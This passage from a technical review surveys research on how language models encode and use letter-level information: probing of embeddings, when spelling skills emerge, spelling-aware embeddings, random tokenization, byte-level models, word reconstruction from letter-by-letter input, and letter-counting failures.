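Kaushal and Mahowald tested whether GPT-J learned letters mainly from alphabetical lists. If it had, first letters should be far easier to detect than the rest, but the probes detected them only slightly more often than second letters. This is evidence against alphabetical order as the main source, but not against text that spells out entire words.

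*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) argues that text that spells out words is too rare to teach models much, because people seldom mention letters that any reader can see. It concludes that the context of a word carries almost no information about its letters. That conclusion is too strong, since the whole-word model learned from context alone and still beat chance by 11 points. The paper may well be right that explicit spelling is too rare to teach much. Settling that would require training a model on a dataset with only the spelled-out words removed.

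### Tokens that training rarely reaches

A model can use these clues only if the token appears often enough in training. Some tokens hardly ever do, for instance because the developers built the tokenizer from text that they later left out of the training data. Training rarely adjusts the embeddings of these *glitch tokens*, so the embeddings may stay close to their random starting values, and a probe on random values scores at chance.

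Kaushal and Mahowald found that letters were slightly easier to read from GPT-J's rarer tokens, which might seem to conflict with this. But the trend was weak, at the edge of statistical significance, and a rare token can still occur thousands of times in a training set of that size. Their experiment with varied cuts also suggests that having too few examples hurts. When they cut half of all words at random, each token had fewer examples and the score fell below that of the standard tokenizer.

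### When letter skills appear

Models start to pick up letter information early in training. In Sato and Sasano's nanoGPT, the probe scored 61.4% at the first of five checkpoints and 66.7% at the end of training. The ability to use this information seems to develop later and more abruptly.

Cosma and colleagues studied this with 19 artificial tasks. Seven only move, remove or replace whole words, while the other 12 require working with letters, such as removing every r or writing each word backwards. The words were random strings of four, six or eight letters, each a single token, in vocabularies of 256 to 32,768. An altered word is no longer in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into single letters. This gives the model scattered evidence of which letters belong to which token.

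Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then climbed steeply. The climb came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens, and earlier in wider models. These are the training steps at which the letter skills appeared for four-letter tokens:

| Vocabulary | 10 million parameters | 45 million | 150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | not within 750,000 | 180,000 | 81,000 |
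| 16,384 | not within 750,000 | 260,000 | 110,000 |

Cosma and colleagues explain the pattern with percolation, a theory of how networks become connected. Picture each token and each letter as a dot, and draw a line whenever the model learns that a token contains a letter. At first the lines join only small, separate clusters. Past a critical number, most of the dots suddenly belong to one network, and at that point, according to the theory, the model begins to generalise. The theory predicts that

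step at which the skill appears ∝ √(vocabulary size × letters per token)

Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay the skill by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. In the table the delay is 260/180 ≈ 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter model and 110/81 ≈ 1.36 for the largest one. Both are close to the predicted value, but two ratios are limited evidence.

When a model acquires an ability also depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs for each of several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The runs at each size differ only in their random starting point. The same ability, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, appeared at widely different times across runs, and in some runs of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average, as in the table,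 so the table's overall trend is more reliable than any single entry.

Part of the suddenness may come from the scoring. Cosma and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches exactly, and their sentences have 16 words. If each word has four letters, reversing a sentence means getting 64 letters right. A model that gets each letter right 90% of the time, independently of the others, reverses 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.1% of sentences correctly. At 99% per letter, it reverses 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53%. Steady improvement in per-letter accuracy would therefore look like a sudden jump in the exact-match score. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching affects the curves, but they cite earlier work in which less strict measures turned upwards at the same point.

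They also trained models on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. With real words, which vary in length and frequency, the standard model didn't learn the letter tasks at all during the run.

### Does supplying the spelling help?

Spelling information clearly helps models with tasks about letters. Cosma and colleagues added a one-million-parameter module that gives a model access to the letters in each token. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a 10-million-parameter model with this module learned the letter tasks after 77,000 steps, about as early as a standard model 15 times its size. It is less clear whether spelling information also helps models predict ordinary text, and two experiments seem to conflict.

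Itzhak and Levy trained a set of embeddings to encode spelling, used them to initialize RoBERTa-Large, and trained the model on English Wikipedia for about 16,000 steps. They trained an otherwise identical model starting from random embeddings. After the first 1,000 steps, the two models' loss (average prediction error) on held-out text never differed by more than 0.01.

Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, built the spelling permanently into the model. They learn one embedding for each of the 256 possible bytes, add up the embeddings of a token's first 16 bytes, and average the result with the ordinary token embedding:

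spelling bee embedding = ½ × (token embedding + scaled sum of byte embeddings)

The method rotates each byte's embedding by an amount that depends on the byte's position before adding it, so "cat" and "act" get different sums. Across models of about 40 to 800 million parameters, this lowered the loss as much as using 8% more computing would have. In the largest model, accuracy at counting a letter in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. With or without the change, the model scored 0% at reversing a word, usually because it wrote the word forwards, so knowing the letters apparently isn't enough to rearrange them.

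The two results differ less than they appear to. The loss of Rabe and colleagues' largest model fell by 0.015, from 2.912 to 2.897. That is not much larger than the gap between Itzhak and Levy's models, whose losses were within 0.01 of each other, although the two losses measure different prediction tasks. Itzhak and Levy also supplied the spelling only once, and later training could overwrite it, while Rabe and colleagues' model receives it with every token.

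More tellingly, most of Rabe and colleagues' gain has little to do with correct spelling. They trained further versions of the largest model with parts of the method changed:

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 2.912 |
| One extra embedding shared by all tokens | 2.912 |
| First letter only | 2.907 |
| Each token given another token's spelling | 2.901 |
| Correct spelling, letter order removed | 2.899 |
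| Correct spelling | 2.897 |

Wrong spellings produced 0.011 of the 0.015 gain, or nearly three quarters, and that part can't come from knowledge of letters. Building embeddings out of shared parts may simply make them easier to train. Correct spelling adds only 0.004, which would be equivalent to about 2% of computing if the same proportion holds. This is consistent with Itzhak and Levy's result. Spelling matters a great deal when someone asks about letters, but ordinary text seldom depends on it, and a model can learn most of the spelling it needs for ordinary text by itself.

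### Random cuts during training

Kaushal and Mahowald's experiment suggested another way to teach letters, by deliberately varying how text is cut into tokens. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) does this for full language models. It first cuts the text normally, then repeatedly picks a random token and splits it in two if both halves are in the vocabulary. "Example" may become "exam" and "ple", and a later split may divide "exam" again. By default, it attempts one split for every ten tokens. The vocabulary doesn't change, so developers can switch the method on or off at any stage of training.

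Sims and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models in this way and then taught them word games, such as picking the word with the most n's from a list of four. All the models received normally split text during the games. Those trained on random splits soon answered almost perfectly, while those trained on normal splits never reached high accuracy. The difference persisted in a 275-million-parameter model, and scores on standard language benchmarks did not fall.

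The method also works on models that have already been trained. After 30,000 steps of normal training, 2,000 more steps with random splits were enough for near-perfect scores on the games. GPT-2 improved much more after 7,000 extra steps with random splits than after 7,000 with normal splits, which brought no improvement.

A possible reason is that, in a model trained with random splits, the hidden states for different cuts of the same word move closer together from layer to layer. This does not happen in the normally trained model. Kaushal and Mahowald's explanation predicts this difference, since the model trained with random splits has learned to treat different cuts as the same word. However, every model was trained on the games before the test, so the results show how easily it could learn to answer such questions rather than how much information about letters it already had.

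### Models that read bytes

A model can also read the bytes of the text directly instead of subword tokens. The sequences are then several times longer, so most recent designs group the bytes into patches inside the model. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted an existing model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, instead of training one from scratch. They first trained new input and output layers to imitate the original tokenizer and its embeddings, then trained the entire model on bytes. The conversion cost less than 1% of what training usually does.

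On CUTE, a benchmark of tasks such as spelling words and swapping their letters, the original Olmo 3 scored 56.9 and the version converted to bytes scored 78.6. But the training text for the conversion included 75 million tokens of CUTE-style exercises, using different words. When Minixhofer and colleagues trained the original model on the same text without converting it, it scored 72.9. So 16 points of the 21.7-point improvement came from further training, almost certainly from the exercises, and the other 5.7 came from the switch to bytes.

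Without the exercises, the converted models did not learn these skills in their short training, even though they had access to the bytes. Three byte-level models of comparable size that other groups had trained from scratch scored between 50.8 and 54.2, below the original Olmo 3, possibly because they had trained on less text. The exercises were all in English and made up only about 0.04% of the training text, but their benefit extended beyond English. On a multilingual benchmark of the same kind, they helped raise the unconverted Olmo 3 from 55.1 to 69.2, within three points of the byte-level version.

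## Converting between tokens and letters inside the network

A probe recovers only part of a token's spelling from its embedding, yet many models can write out most tokens letter by letter. They can also read text given one letter at a time, which is rare in their training data. In both cases, much of the conversion between tokens and letters happens in the layers above the embedding.

### Spelling out a token

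Hiraoka and Inui tested how well four models of about 7 billion parameters could spell the lower-case tokens in their vocabularies that begin a word and have at least five letters. Their prompt gave three worked examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", followed by a new token. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its 19,724 tokens correctly, but Amber spelled only 58.9% of its 6,130. All four models got the first letter right over 94% of the time and the fifth over 70%. Long tokens were barely harder to spell than short ones.

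Hiraoka and Inui then trained separate probes to predict each of a token's first five letters from its embedding alone. First-letter accuracy was over 80% in every model but Amber. The probes' accuracy fell at each later position, and faster than the models' own spelling accuracy, so the models must get some of the later letters from somewhere other than what these probes can read in the embedding.

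To find out where, Hiraoka and Inui trained probes on the hidden states of each layer, at the position just before the next letter. For the third letter of "token", the input so far is "token : t o", and the probe predicts k from the hidden state at o. In most of the models, accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dropped in the middle, and then rose steeply until it was almost perfect. This rise, which they call the "breakthrough", comes a little under halfway through LLaMA3's layers and later in Gemma. Amber's rise is smaller. When they separated the letters with slashes instead of spaces, the breakthrough came at about the same layer.

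High accuracy in the last layer is expected because the model computes its next token from that hidden state, so a probe there should do about as well as the model itself. The depth at which the letter appears is the more useful finding, and two further measurements are relevant to why it appears there.

One is the average attention from the positions in the spelling to the token being spelled, which Hiraoka and Inui measured. In three of the four models, this attention peaks in the same layer as the steep rise, with Amber again the exception.

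The other concerns neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward blocks. Hiraoka and Inui scored each neuron by how much its activity raises the probability of the correct letter, and kept those that ranked in the top 1% for at least 750 of 1,000 tokens. The neurons for the first letter were mostly in the middle layers, while those for later letters were more often near the end. In LLaMA3, switching off the 100 most influential neurons for the first or second letter reduced accuracy slightly, but switching off those for the third, fourth or fifth reduced it much more. They don't compare this with switching off 100 random neurons, so some of the lost accuracy could come from general damage to the model.

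Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the upper layers store most of the knowledge of letters after the first. Their layer probes can't establish this, because they read only the position where the next letter is due, not the hidden states of the token being spelled. The letter could be present at the token's own position from an early layer, with attention moving it to the answer position only later. The attention peak matches the steep rise, which fits this explanation well. An activation patching experiment in *A is for Absorption* fits it well too. When Gemma 2 2B was asked for the first letter of a word, the information stayed at the word's position until about layer 18 and then moved to the position where the answer was due.

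The letters already written also help. After "t o k e", an n is easy to guess even without seeing the token. The model can use those earlier letters when it spells, but the embedding probe must predict the fifth letter without the first four. This difference accounts for part of the widening gap between the two. It may also explain why long tokens are no harder to spell, since a few correct letters often determine the rest.

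### What is stored with the word, and what the question adds

Acharya and colleagues separated what a model holds about a word in any context from what appears only when someone asks. They compared two prompts:

- The word "cat" appears in this sentence.
- The last letter of the word "cat" is

In these models, a position can receive information only from the text before it. In the neutral sentence, only the opening words and a quotation mark come before the tokens of "cat", so no question can affect what a probe reads there. Acharya and colleagues trained the same kind of linear probe at the word and at the final position of each prompt, in all 16 models. The control is the baseline described earlier, which uses the word's length and set of letters, or only the set of letters when length is the answer.

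The table gives the control's accuracy and the number of percentage points by which the probes beat it, averaged over the models.

| Property | Control | At the word, no question | Final position, no question | Final position, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7% | +50.8 | +43.6 | +53.7 |
| Last letter | 54.7% | +31.4 | +11.5 | +35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2% | +16.5 | +8.4 | +28.3 |
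| Word length | 36.3% | +0.3 | +2.9 | +19.3 |

The "at the word" column shows the stored signal. As reported earlier, roughly 70% of it is already in the embedding, and it does not grow reliably with model size. The extra signal that appears with the question does grow, by about 13 points for the last letter and 19 for the most frequent letter with every tenfold increase in parameters. All of this growth happens in the later layers. In the first quarter of the network, the extra signal is about the same at every size.

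In small models, the final position holds less information about letters than the word's position does, while in large models it holds more. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, beats the control on the last letter by 30.7 points at the word's position but by only 25.7 at the final position. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the margins are 34.4 and 43.4 points.

About 70% of the gain for the last letter depends on asking about the last letter specifically. Another 22% appears when the prompt merely leads up to some answer ("Consider the word 'cat'. The answer is"), and asking about a different property of the word's letters adds the other 8%.

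In the later layers, the final position should increasingly contain the answer that the model is about to give. Larger models answer such questions better, so a probe there would score higher even if they stored no more about spelling. But in small models, the probe must detect more than the upcoming answer. With three worked examples in the prompt, it beat the three smallest models' own answers about the last letter by 42 points on average, so these models encoded the letter but often didn't output it. In the three largest models, the difference was only about one point. The probe already scored 99 to 100% on those models, and when Acharya and colleagues allowed for this ceiling, they no longer found a reliable trend with size.

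They do not establish what produces the late signal. The model may be combining information from a word's tokens, computing something new, or rewriting the letter in a form that a linear probe can read more easily.

Multi-token words are a plausible source of some of the signal, because no single embedding covers the whole word. *SubTokenTest* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B to count letters from the last token of a sequence. The probes scored low at the embedding, which reflects only that last token, but their scores rose sharply within the first two or three layers as information arrived from the earlier tokens. This transfer happens far too early to be the late signal itself, but it shows that information about a word's letters can move between positions well before the model answers.

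### Word length

In the word length row, the probe at the word can predict length, but not appreciably better than a control that uses only the set of letters in the word. That set is a fair guide to length, since a word with eight different letters has at least eight letters. In the version of the test with three worked examples, the control predicts the right length 35% of the time, compared with 18.5% for always giving the most common length. This result doesn't contradict Sato and Sasano, who had to match token lengths because embeddings carry information about length, since the control here already predicts length fairly well.

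A model evidently works out a word's length when asked, since the probe at the final position beats the control by 19 points without worked examples and by 38 with three. By contrast, most of the information about the last letter is available at the word itself, before the model is asked for it. All these probes are linear, however, so the word's hidden states could still hold its length in a form that only a more complex probe could read.

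### Presence and position

Hiraoka and Inui tested something different from the presence-probe studies described earlier and judged the results differently. Their section title "Embeddings do not Know Characters" therefore need not contradict the finding that probes could usually detect whether a token contains a given letter.

| Study | What the probe must find | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
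| Kaushal and Mahowald, repeated by Sato and Sasano | Whether a letter is in the token (GPT-J) | Guessing, 50% | 84.0% |
| Itzhak and Levy | The whole spelling (GPT-2) | Random vectors, 0% | 16.5% |
| MW and JB | The first letter (GPT-J) | The model's own answers, 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Hiraoka and Inui | The letter at a given position (three models) | The model's own spelling | Over 80% for the first letter, less for later ones |

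The results depend most on which property the probe tests. "Eat", "tea" and "ate" contain the same letters, so an embedding that recorded only which letters are present would be enough for a presence probe to classify all three correctly, but it would be little help to a probe that has to name the second letter. Kaushal and Mahowald's probe only had to detect whether a letter was present, not where it was, which is also why it could find second letters almost as often as first letters, while Hiraoka and Inui's scores fell with position.

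The scores also need different baselines. A presence probe gets half its answers right by guessing, whereas always naming the most common first letter would be right for only about 12% of Acharya and colleagues' words. Against those baselines, 80% on first letters is at least as impressive as 84% on a yes-or-no question. Hiraoka and Inui compared their probes with the model's own spelling. That is the right comparison for testing whether the embedding is enough to spell with, but it makes a respectable probe score look like a failure if the question is whether the embedding contains any spelling information at all.

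The type of probe explains less, since Kaushal and Mahowald used small neural networks, as did Hiraoka and Inui. Such probes can extract more information than linear ones, but *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that memorisation accounts for some of the difference when probing for word identity and grammatical endings.

If anything, Hiraoka and Inui's scores for the embedding are too high. They split tokens between the training and test sets at random and, unlike Itzhak and Levy, did not prevent related words from appearing in both. A word and its plural usually share their first five letters, which are the letters the probes had to predict.

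The results are consistent with each other if embeddings contain a lot of information about which letters are in a token and which comes first, but much less about the order of the rest. Hiraoka and Inui's title overstates this. Their more careful wording, that embeddings do not *fully* encode the characters, agrees with all four rows of the table.

### Reading text cut in unusual ways

A model faces the reverse problem when it receives letters and has to work out the word. *StochasTok* trains a model on unusual ways of splitting text into tokens, but researchers can also give such splits to a model without that training. The text is the same, but the model receives a sequence of token numbers that rarely appeared in its training data.

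Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with the prompts cut at random or letter by letter. They report the share of its normal score that each model kept:

| Model | Random cuts | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Scores generally fell further as the pieces got smaller. The models with the best normal scores also kept the largest share of them.

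These shares overstate how much the weaker models retain, because guessing already earns points on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% with letter-by-letter input, so it kept 32.4/77.0 ≈ 42% of its score. But guessing would give about 25%, so OLMo kept only (32.4 − 25)/(77.0 − 25) ≈ 14% of its margin over guessing. Qwen's accuracy on the same questions fell only from 86.4% to 83.8%, so its share is about the same by either measure.

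Llama did better on some tasks when its input was split differently. Its accuracy at inventing a list of words to fit an acronym rose from 49.7% to 57.4% with letter-by-letter input, and its accuracy at matching code to a description rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. It also counted letters slightly better. The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

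Direct access to letters doesn't always help. On CUTE, the benchmark of spelling and letter-swapping tasks, all three models did worse with letter-by-letter input, and Llama lost 15 points. Zheng and colleagues split the whole prompt into letters, including the instructions, so any benefit from seeing the letters has to outweigh the difficulty of reading the instructions in that form.

### Rebuilding whole words

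In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can put a word back together when it arrives in pieces, such as "cats" split into "ca" and "ts". They took words that are normally single tokens, split each into two to five pieces, and gave them to Llama 2 7B after 100 tokens of ordinary context. At each layer, they found the token embedding most similar to the hidden state at the last piece. If the model had put the word back together, the state at "ts" should resemble the embedding of "cats".

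From about layer 8, the closest embedding was usually that of the original word, and the share of words for which this held passed 80% at layer 15. For 93.2% of the words, it held in at least one layer. When words were misspelled by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the closest embedding was that of the correctly spelled word in only about 40% of cases.

Words that normally take several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues transplanted the hidden state of the last token into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time, even though a single hidden state had replaced all of its tokens. For 22.6% of these words, the model failed to write out the word with the hidden state from any layer.

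They also looked at how the network combines the pieces into a word. In the first two layers, the last token attends more to the preceding pieces than it would to separate words, and in later layers it attends less. For 85% of the words they examined, a feed-forward block added an update pointing towards the whole word before that word became readable in the hidden state. So it appears that attention collects the pieces and the feed-forward blocks supply the whole word.

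Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, extended this to text cut entirely into letters. At each letter's position, they listed the five vocabulary tokens that best match the hidden state. They then checked which of the text's normal tokens appeared anywhere in these lists:

recovery score = normal tokens that appear in the lists / all different normal tokens in the text

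If a question normally has ten different tokens and eight of them appear in the lists at some layer, that layer scores 80%. Across three models and four question sets, the best layer scored between 51.1% and 96.8%. These scores include tokens that appeared at the wrong place in the text, but they fell only slightly when matches counted only at the token's own letters.

The score doesn't explain by itself why some models cope better than others. These are the results on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions:

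| Model | Normal accuracy | Letter by letter | Best recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Qwen has the lowest recovery score but loses the least accuracy. Yang and colleagues argue that recovery in the early layers matters most, and comparisons within a model family support this. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models recover fewer words in those layers and lose more accuracy. The pattern does not hold between families. Mistral 7B recovers words about as well as Qwen2.5-7B, but it loses 58.4 points on ARC-Easy, while Qwen2.5-7B loses 2.3.

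### Do models depend on the rebuilt words?

Yang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the rebuilt word by subtracting it from the hidden state, as MW and JB did with first letters. They treated each normal token's weights in the unembedding as a direction, and at the positions of that token's letters they removed the part of the hidden state along that direction. They repeated this in every layer from a chosen starting point to the end. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers but hardly at all when they started late. Starting early greatly reduced accuracy even in Llama 3.2, where only about a quarter of the tokens are recoverable in the early layers.

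The late-start result suggests that the model no longer needs the rebuilt words once it has worked out what the text means. The early-start result is weaker evidence than it looks. Starting early means removing directions in many more layers, and Yang and colleagues report no comparison with removing unrelated directions. They also measure recovery with the input embeddings but remove directions taken from the unembedding. These are separate tables in Qwen2.5-7B, so what they removed isn't quite what they had detected.

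Yang and colleagues found further evidence in a second experiment, where they blocked attention only between letters of the same word. Accuracy fell substantially when the blocking began in early layers, and blocking just the first five layers lowered the recovery score in all three models.

They then asked a model for the capital of France, letter by letter, and blocked attention only among the six letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" dropped from 0.9998 to 0.18, followed by Rome at 0.17, Berlin at 0.12 and Madrid at 0.07. The model still predicted capital cities but had lost most of the information about which country was meant. General damage is unlikely to produce such a specific error. This is a single example, but together with the wider results it is good evidence that models depend on reassembling letters into words. It is a separate question whether a rebuilt word triggers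 a refusal as reliably as the original token would.

### Chat models and base models

Most of this work used chat models, which developers train first to predict text and then on instructions and responses. Zheng and colleagues also tried base models, which have had only the first kind of training, and these failed badly. One began its reply to a letter-by-letter request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". At best, 32% of the words the base models wrote were on a list of the 10,000 most common English words.

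The base models nevertheless seem to understand the input. A Llama 3.1 base model correctly repeated words cut into unusual pieces 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the chat version at 92.0%. Zheng and colleagues also showed both versions a misspelled word next to a correctly spelled word cut into unusual pieces and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the chat model 55.8%, while guessing would give 50%. Both apparently treat unusual cuts as spelling mistakes. A base model continues a text in the style it started in, so it produces more mistakes after such input, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written.

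Further training runs on a small Llama model support this explanation. After the model was trained on instructions and responses, 79% of the words in its replies to letter-by-letter input were on the list. The figure was 7% when Zheng and colleagues left out the markers that separate the request from the reply, and 18% when they kept the markers but used them to divide ordinary passages in two. To reach 79%, the model needed both real requests and markers showing where its reply begins.

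### Other languages

English is a favourable case, because tokenizers usually give it many whole-word tokens and models see a great deal of it. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran six benchmarks in up to 27 languages. These are the average shares of their normal scores that the models lost:

| Model | Random cuts | Letter by letter |
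|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In Zheng and colleagues' English tests, the same Llama model lost only 12.3% with text split at random and 20.6% with text split letter by letter. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but Ghosh and Jyothi found English among the most stable languages in their own tests. Performance tended to drop more in languages that the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces.

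Splitting text in unusual places usually produces more tokens, which could itself hurt performance. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated one benchmark using only splits that kept the token count within 5% of normal. Most of the performance loss remained, so the position of the splits matters as well as their number. The loss was slightly smaller in larger models. On a reading test, the loss from random splits fell from 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

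Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to reduce the problem by training Qwen3-8B further on 1,116 English questions, each cut into tokens in up to 30 ways. Accuracy with random cuts rose from 71.8% to 74.8% across the languages, and they describe the method as an effective remedy. But accuracy with normal cuts also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss from random cuts barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. Training on 30 identical, normally cut copies of each question raised accuracy with random cuts to 73.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice with the questions, and varying the cuts added about one point.

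## Counting and locating letters

A model that can spell out "strawberry" letter by letter may still answer that the word contains two r's. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clip from September 2026 in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". The chatbot spelled the word correctly, with all four e's, but insisted that there were three.

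There are three possible explanations for such mistakes:

- **The letters are missing.** The model's internals hold too little information about the letters in the word.
- **The count is encoded but not used.** A probe can find it, but it doesn't affect the answer.
- **The counting fails.** The model has the letters and adds them up wrongly.

If letters are missing from the model's representation of a word, the model should also misspell the word, and it should do worse when long tokens hide more letters. If the count is encoded but not used, a probe should recover it more accurately than the model's answers do. If the counting itself fails, mistakes should continue even after the model has written the letters out. The "seventeen" clip is a case of failed counting, but it is one conversation with one voice model, and different models may fail for different reasons.

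### Four tasks in CharBench

Edman, Schmid and Fraser published the CUTE benchmark in 2024. According to Acharya and colleagues' summary, they found that models could spell their tokens but often failed to use the spelling to manipulate text. Most of CUTE's words are common and form a single token, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how the tokenizer's way of splitting words affects the answers.

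Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, built a much larger benchmark to study those effects. They took 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from ordinary text, balanced by length, and asked four kinds of question:

- How many times does s appear in "mississippi"? (4)
- How many different characters are in "balloon"? (5)
- Where does e first occur in "cheese", counting from 0? (2)
- Where does n last occur in "cinnamon", counting from 0? (7)

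The prompt told the models to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first. These are the percentages they got right:

| Model | Count one letter | Count different letters | First occurrence | Last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 27.1 |
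| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9 | 43.1 | 34.1 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 |
| Average | 77.3 | 48.0 | 43.6 | 32.4 |

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. The differences between tasks are more informative than the scores.

Counting one letter may look easier here than it is. Uzan and Pinter balanced the lengths of the words but don't describe balancing the answers. A letter that occurs in a short word usually occurs only once, so a model could score well by nearly always answering 1. Mistral 7B seems to have done this. It was right 71.7% of the time on this task but came last on the other three, and its accuracy fell steeply as the true count rose. Models also tended to undercount.

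### What makes a letter hard to count or find

Uzan and Pinter then correlated correctness with properties of the word and its tokens. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls perfectly in line with the property, and 0 that there is no linear relation. These are averages over the seven models:

| Task | Word length | Right answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token holding the letter |
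|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | – |
| Count different letters | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | – |
| First occurrence | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Last occurrence | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

When a model counts one letter in a word, its accuracy depends most on the true count, then on the word's length, and hardly at all on the number of tokens. Models were better at counting the distinct letters in a word when most of its letters were distinct. If no letter repeats, the answer is the word's length, so a model can get it right without detecting repeats.

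Models tend to locate letters less accurately in longer tokens. In GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, the length of the token containing the letter correlated with accuracy more strongly than any other property tested, at −0.25 for first occurrences and −0.26 for last ones. This fits the earlier probing results, in which embeddings held much more information about which letters a token contains than about their order. But the effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.26 accounts for only 0.26² ≈ 7% of the variation in correctness. It also overlaps with the effect of word length, because long tokens tend to occur in long words. In the weaker models, the letter's position in the word often mattered more than token length.

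### A count that does not reach the answer

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the letter count inside Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The right answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that, and the chat versions scored around 40%. The Gemma and Qwen base models answered 1 almost every time, while the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly.

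Linear probes did far better, reading the count at the last token of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers, whether or not the model then answered correctly. For Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens scored over 90% in the early layers, but accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

To find which components help or hurt, Datta and colleagues needed a finer measure than right or wrong. They used the *logit difference*, where a logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities:

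logit difference = score of the right answer − average score of the two strongest wrong answers

Suppose a model has to count the p's in "apple" and gives scores of 14 to "1", 13 to "2" and 10 to "3". The logit difference, which is the right answer's score minus the average score of the wrong answers, is 13 − (14 + 10)/2 = 1. It is positive even though the model would answer "1". Datta and colleagues therefore also tracked the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the right one. Here that gap is 0.72 − 0.27 = 0.45, if no other token gets any probability.

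They then used the logit difference in activation patching, with pairs of prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" (1) and "The number of a's in ada is" (2). The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the "apple" prompt, save its internal states and measure the logit difference for "1".
2. Run the "ada" prompt and measure the logit difference for "1" again. It should now be lower.
3. Run the "ada" prompt once more, but replace the output of one component with the saved output from "apple".
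4. Calculate how much of the lost difference has come back.

restoration = (patched − ada) / (apple − ada)

If the logit difference is 2 for "apple", −1 for "ada" and 0.5 after patching, restoration is (0.5 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.5, so that component restores half of the preference for "1". A negative value means the component shifts the model away from the right answer.

No single attention head carried the letter information. Restorations of under 5% were scattered across many layers, and one head in the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a restoration of about −10 to −15%.

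Datta and colleagues also applied the unembedding to the hidden states of earlier layers (the logit lens) to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. When the model was wrong, the gap between its answer and the right one widened mostly near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention added about 9 percentage points to the gap and its feed-forward block about 8, while the previous layer's feed-forward block added 4. In Llama 3.2 3B, the final feed-forward block added about 7.5 points and the other late components almost nothing. Datta and colleagues conclude that models work out the count and that late components then suppress it.

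The word "suppress" may be too strong. The logit-lens results come from about 100 questions that the model got wrong, so a gap between the wrong and right answers had to open at some layer. If a model's answer forms only in the last layers, the gap will open there even if the right answer was never ahead. The head with negative restoration is better evidence of suppression, but its effect is small. The probes far outperform the models, which is stronger evidence that models fail to use a count they have encoded, provided the probes really read the count.

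### Shortcuts in count probes

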